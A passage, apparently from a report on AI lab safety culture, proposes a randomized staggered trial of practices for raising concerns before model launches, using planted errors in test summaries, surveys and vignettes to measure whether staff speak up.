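A lab could find out whether any of these practices work by introducing them in some teams before others. For example, a lab with 30 teams that contribute to launches could pick 15 at random to start graded assertiveness and written answers now, and have the other 15 start six months later. Picking at random avoids the weakness of the veterans' hospital study, in which the hospitals that were most ready tended to train first. The power to halt a launch is harder to test this way because it affects every team that works on the model.

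Each month, someone outside the team puts one deliberate error into a draft test summary, such as a count that includes crashed attempts. Staff know this will happen at some point but not when, and the organizers correct the error before anyone relies on the draft. Over six months, each group of teams would face 90 errors. The lab would measure:

- the share of planted errors that somebody challenges, and how long it takes
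- the number of concerns people say, in an anonymous survey, that they withheld in the past four weeks
- the share of real concerns that received a written answer, and the share that changed a test, a safeguard or a launch
- the hours and days of delay that the practices cost

If teams with the new practices challenged 70% of the errors and the waiting teams challenged 50%, the lab would have about a 79% chance of getting a statistically significant result. The true chance would be lower because members of the same team tend to behave alike. Teams also talk to each other, so the waiting teams might pick up the practices early, which would make the difference look smaller. Assigning whole product groups at random would reduce this problem but leave fewer units to compare.

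Planted errors would test whether people challenge a concrete mistake, but not whether they would question the launch itself. To test that, the lab could give staff in both groups a vignette about an upcoming release and ask what they would say and to whom. It should also ask people who noticed a planted error but said nothing why they kept quiet. If most of them feared a colleague's reaction, the lab should work on how its leaders respond. If most thought the launch would go ahead anyway, it should first address who has the power to stop one.
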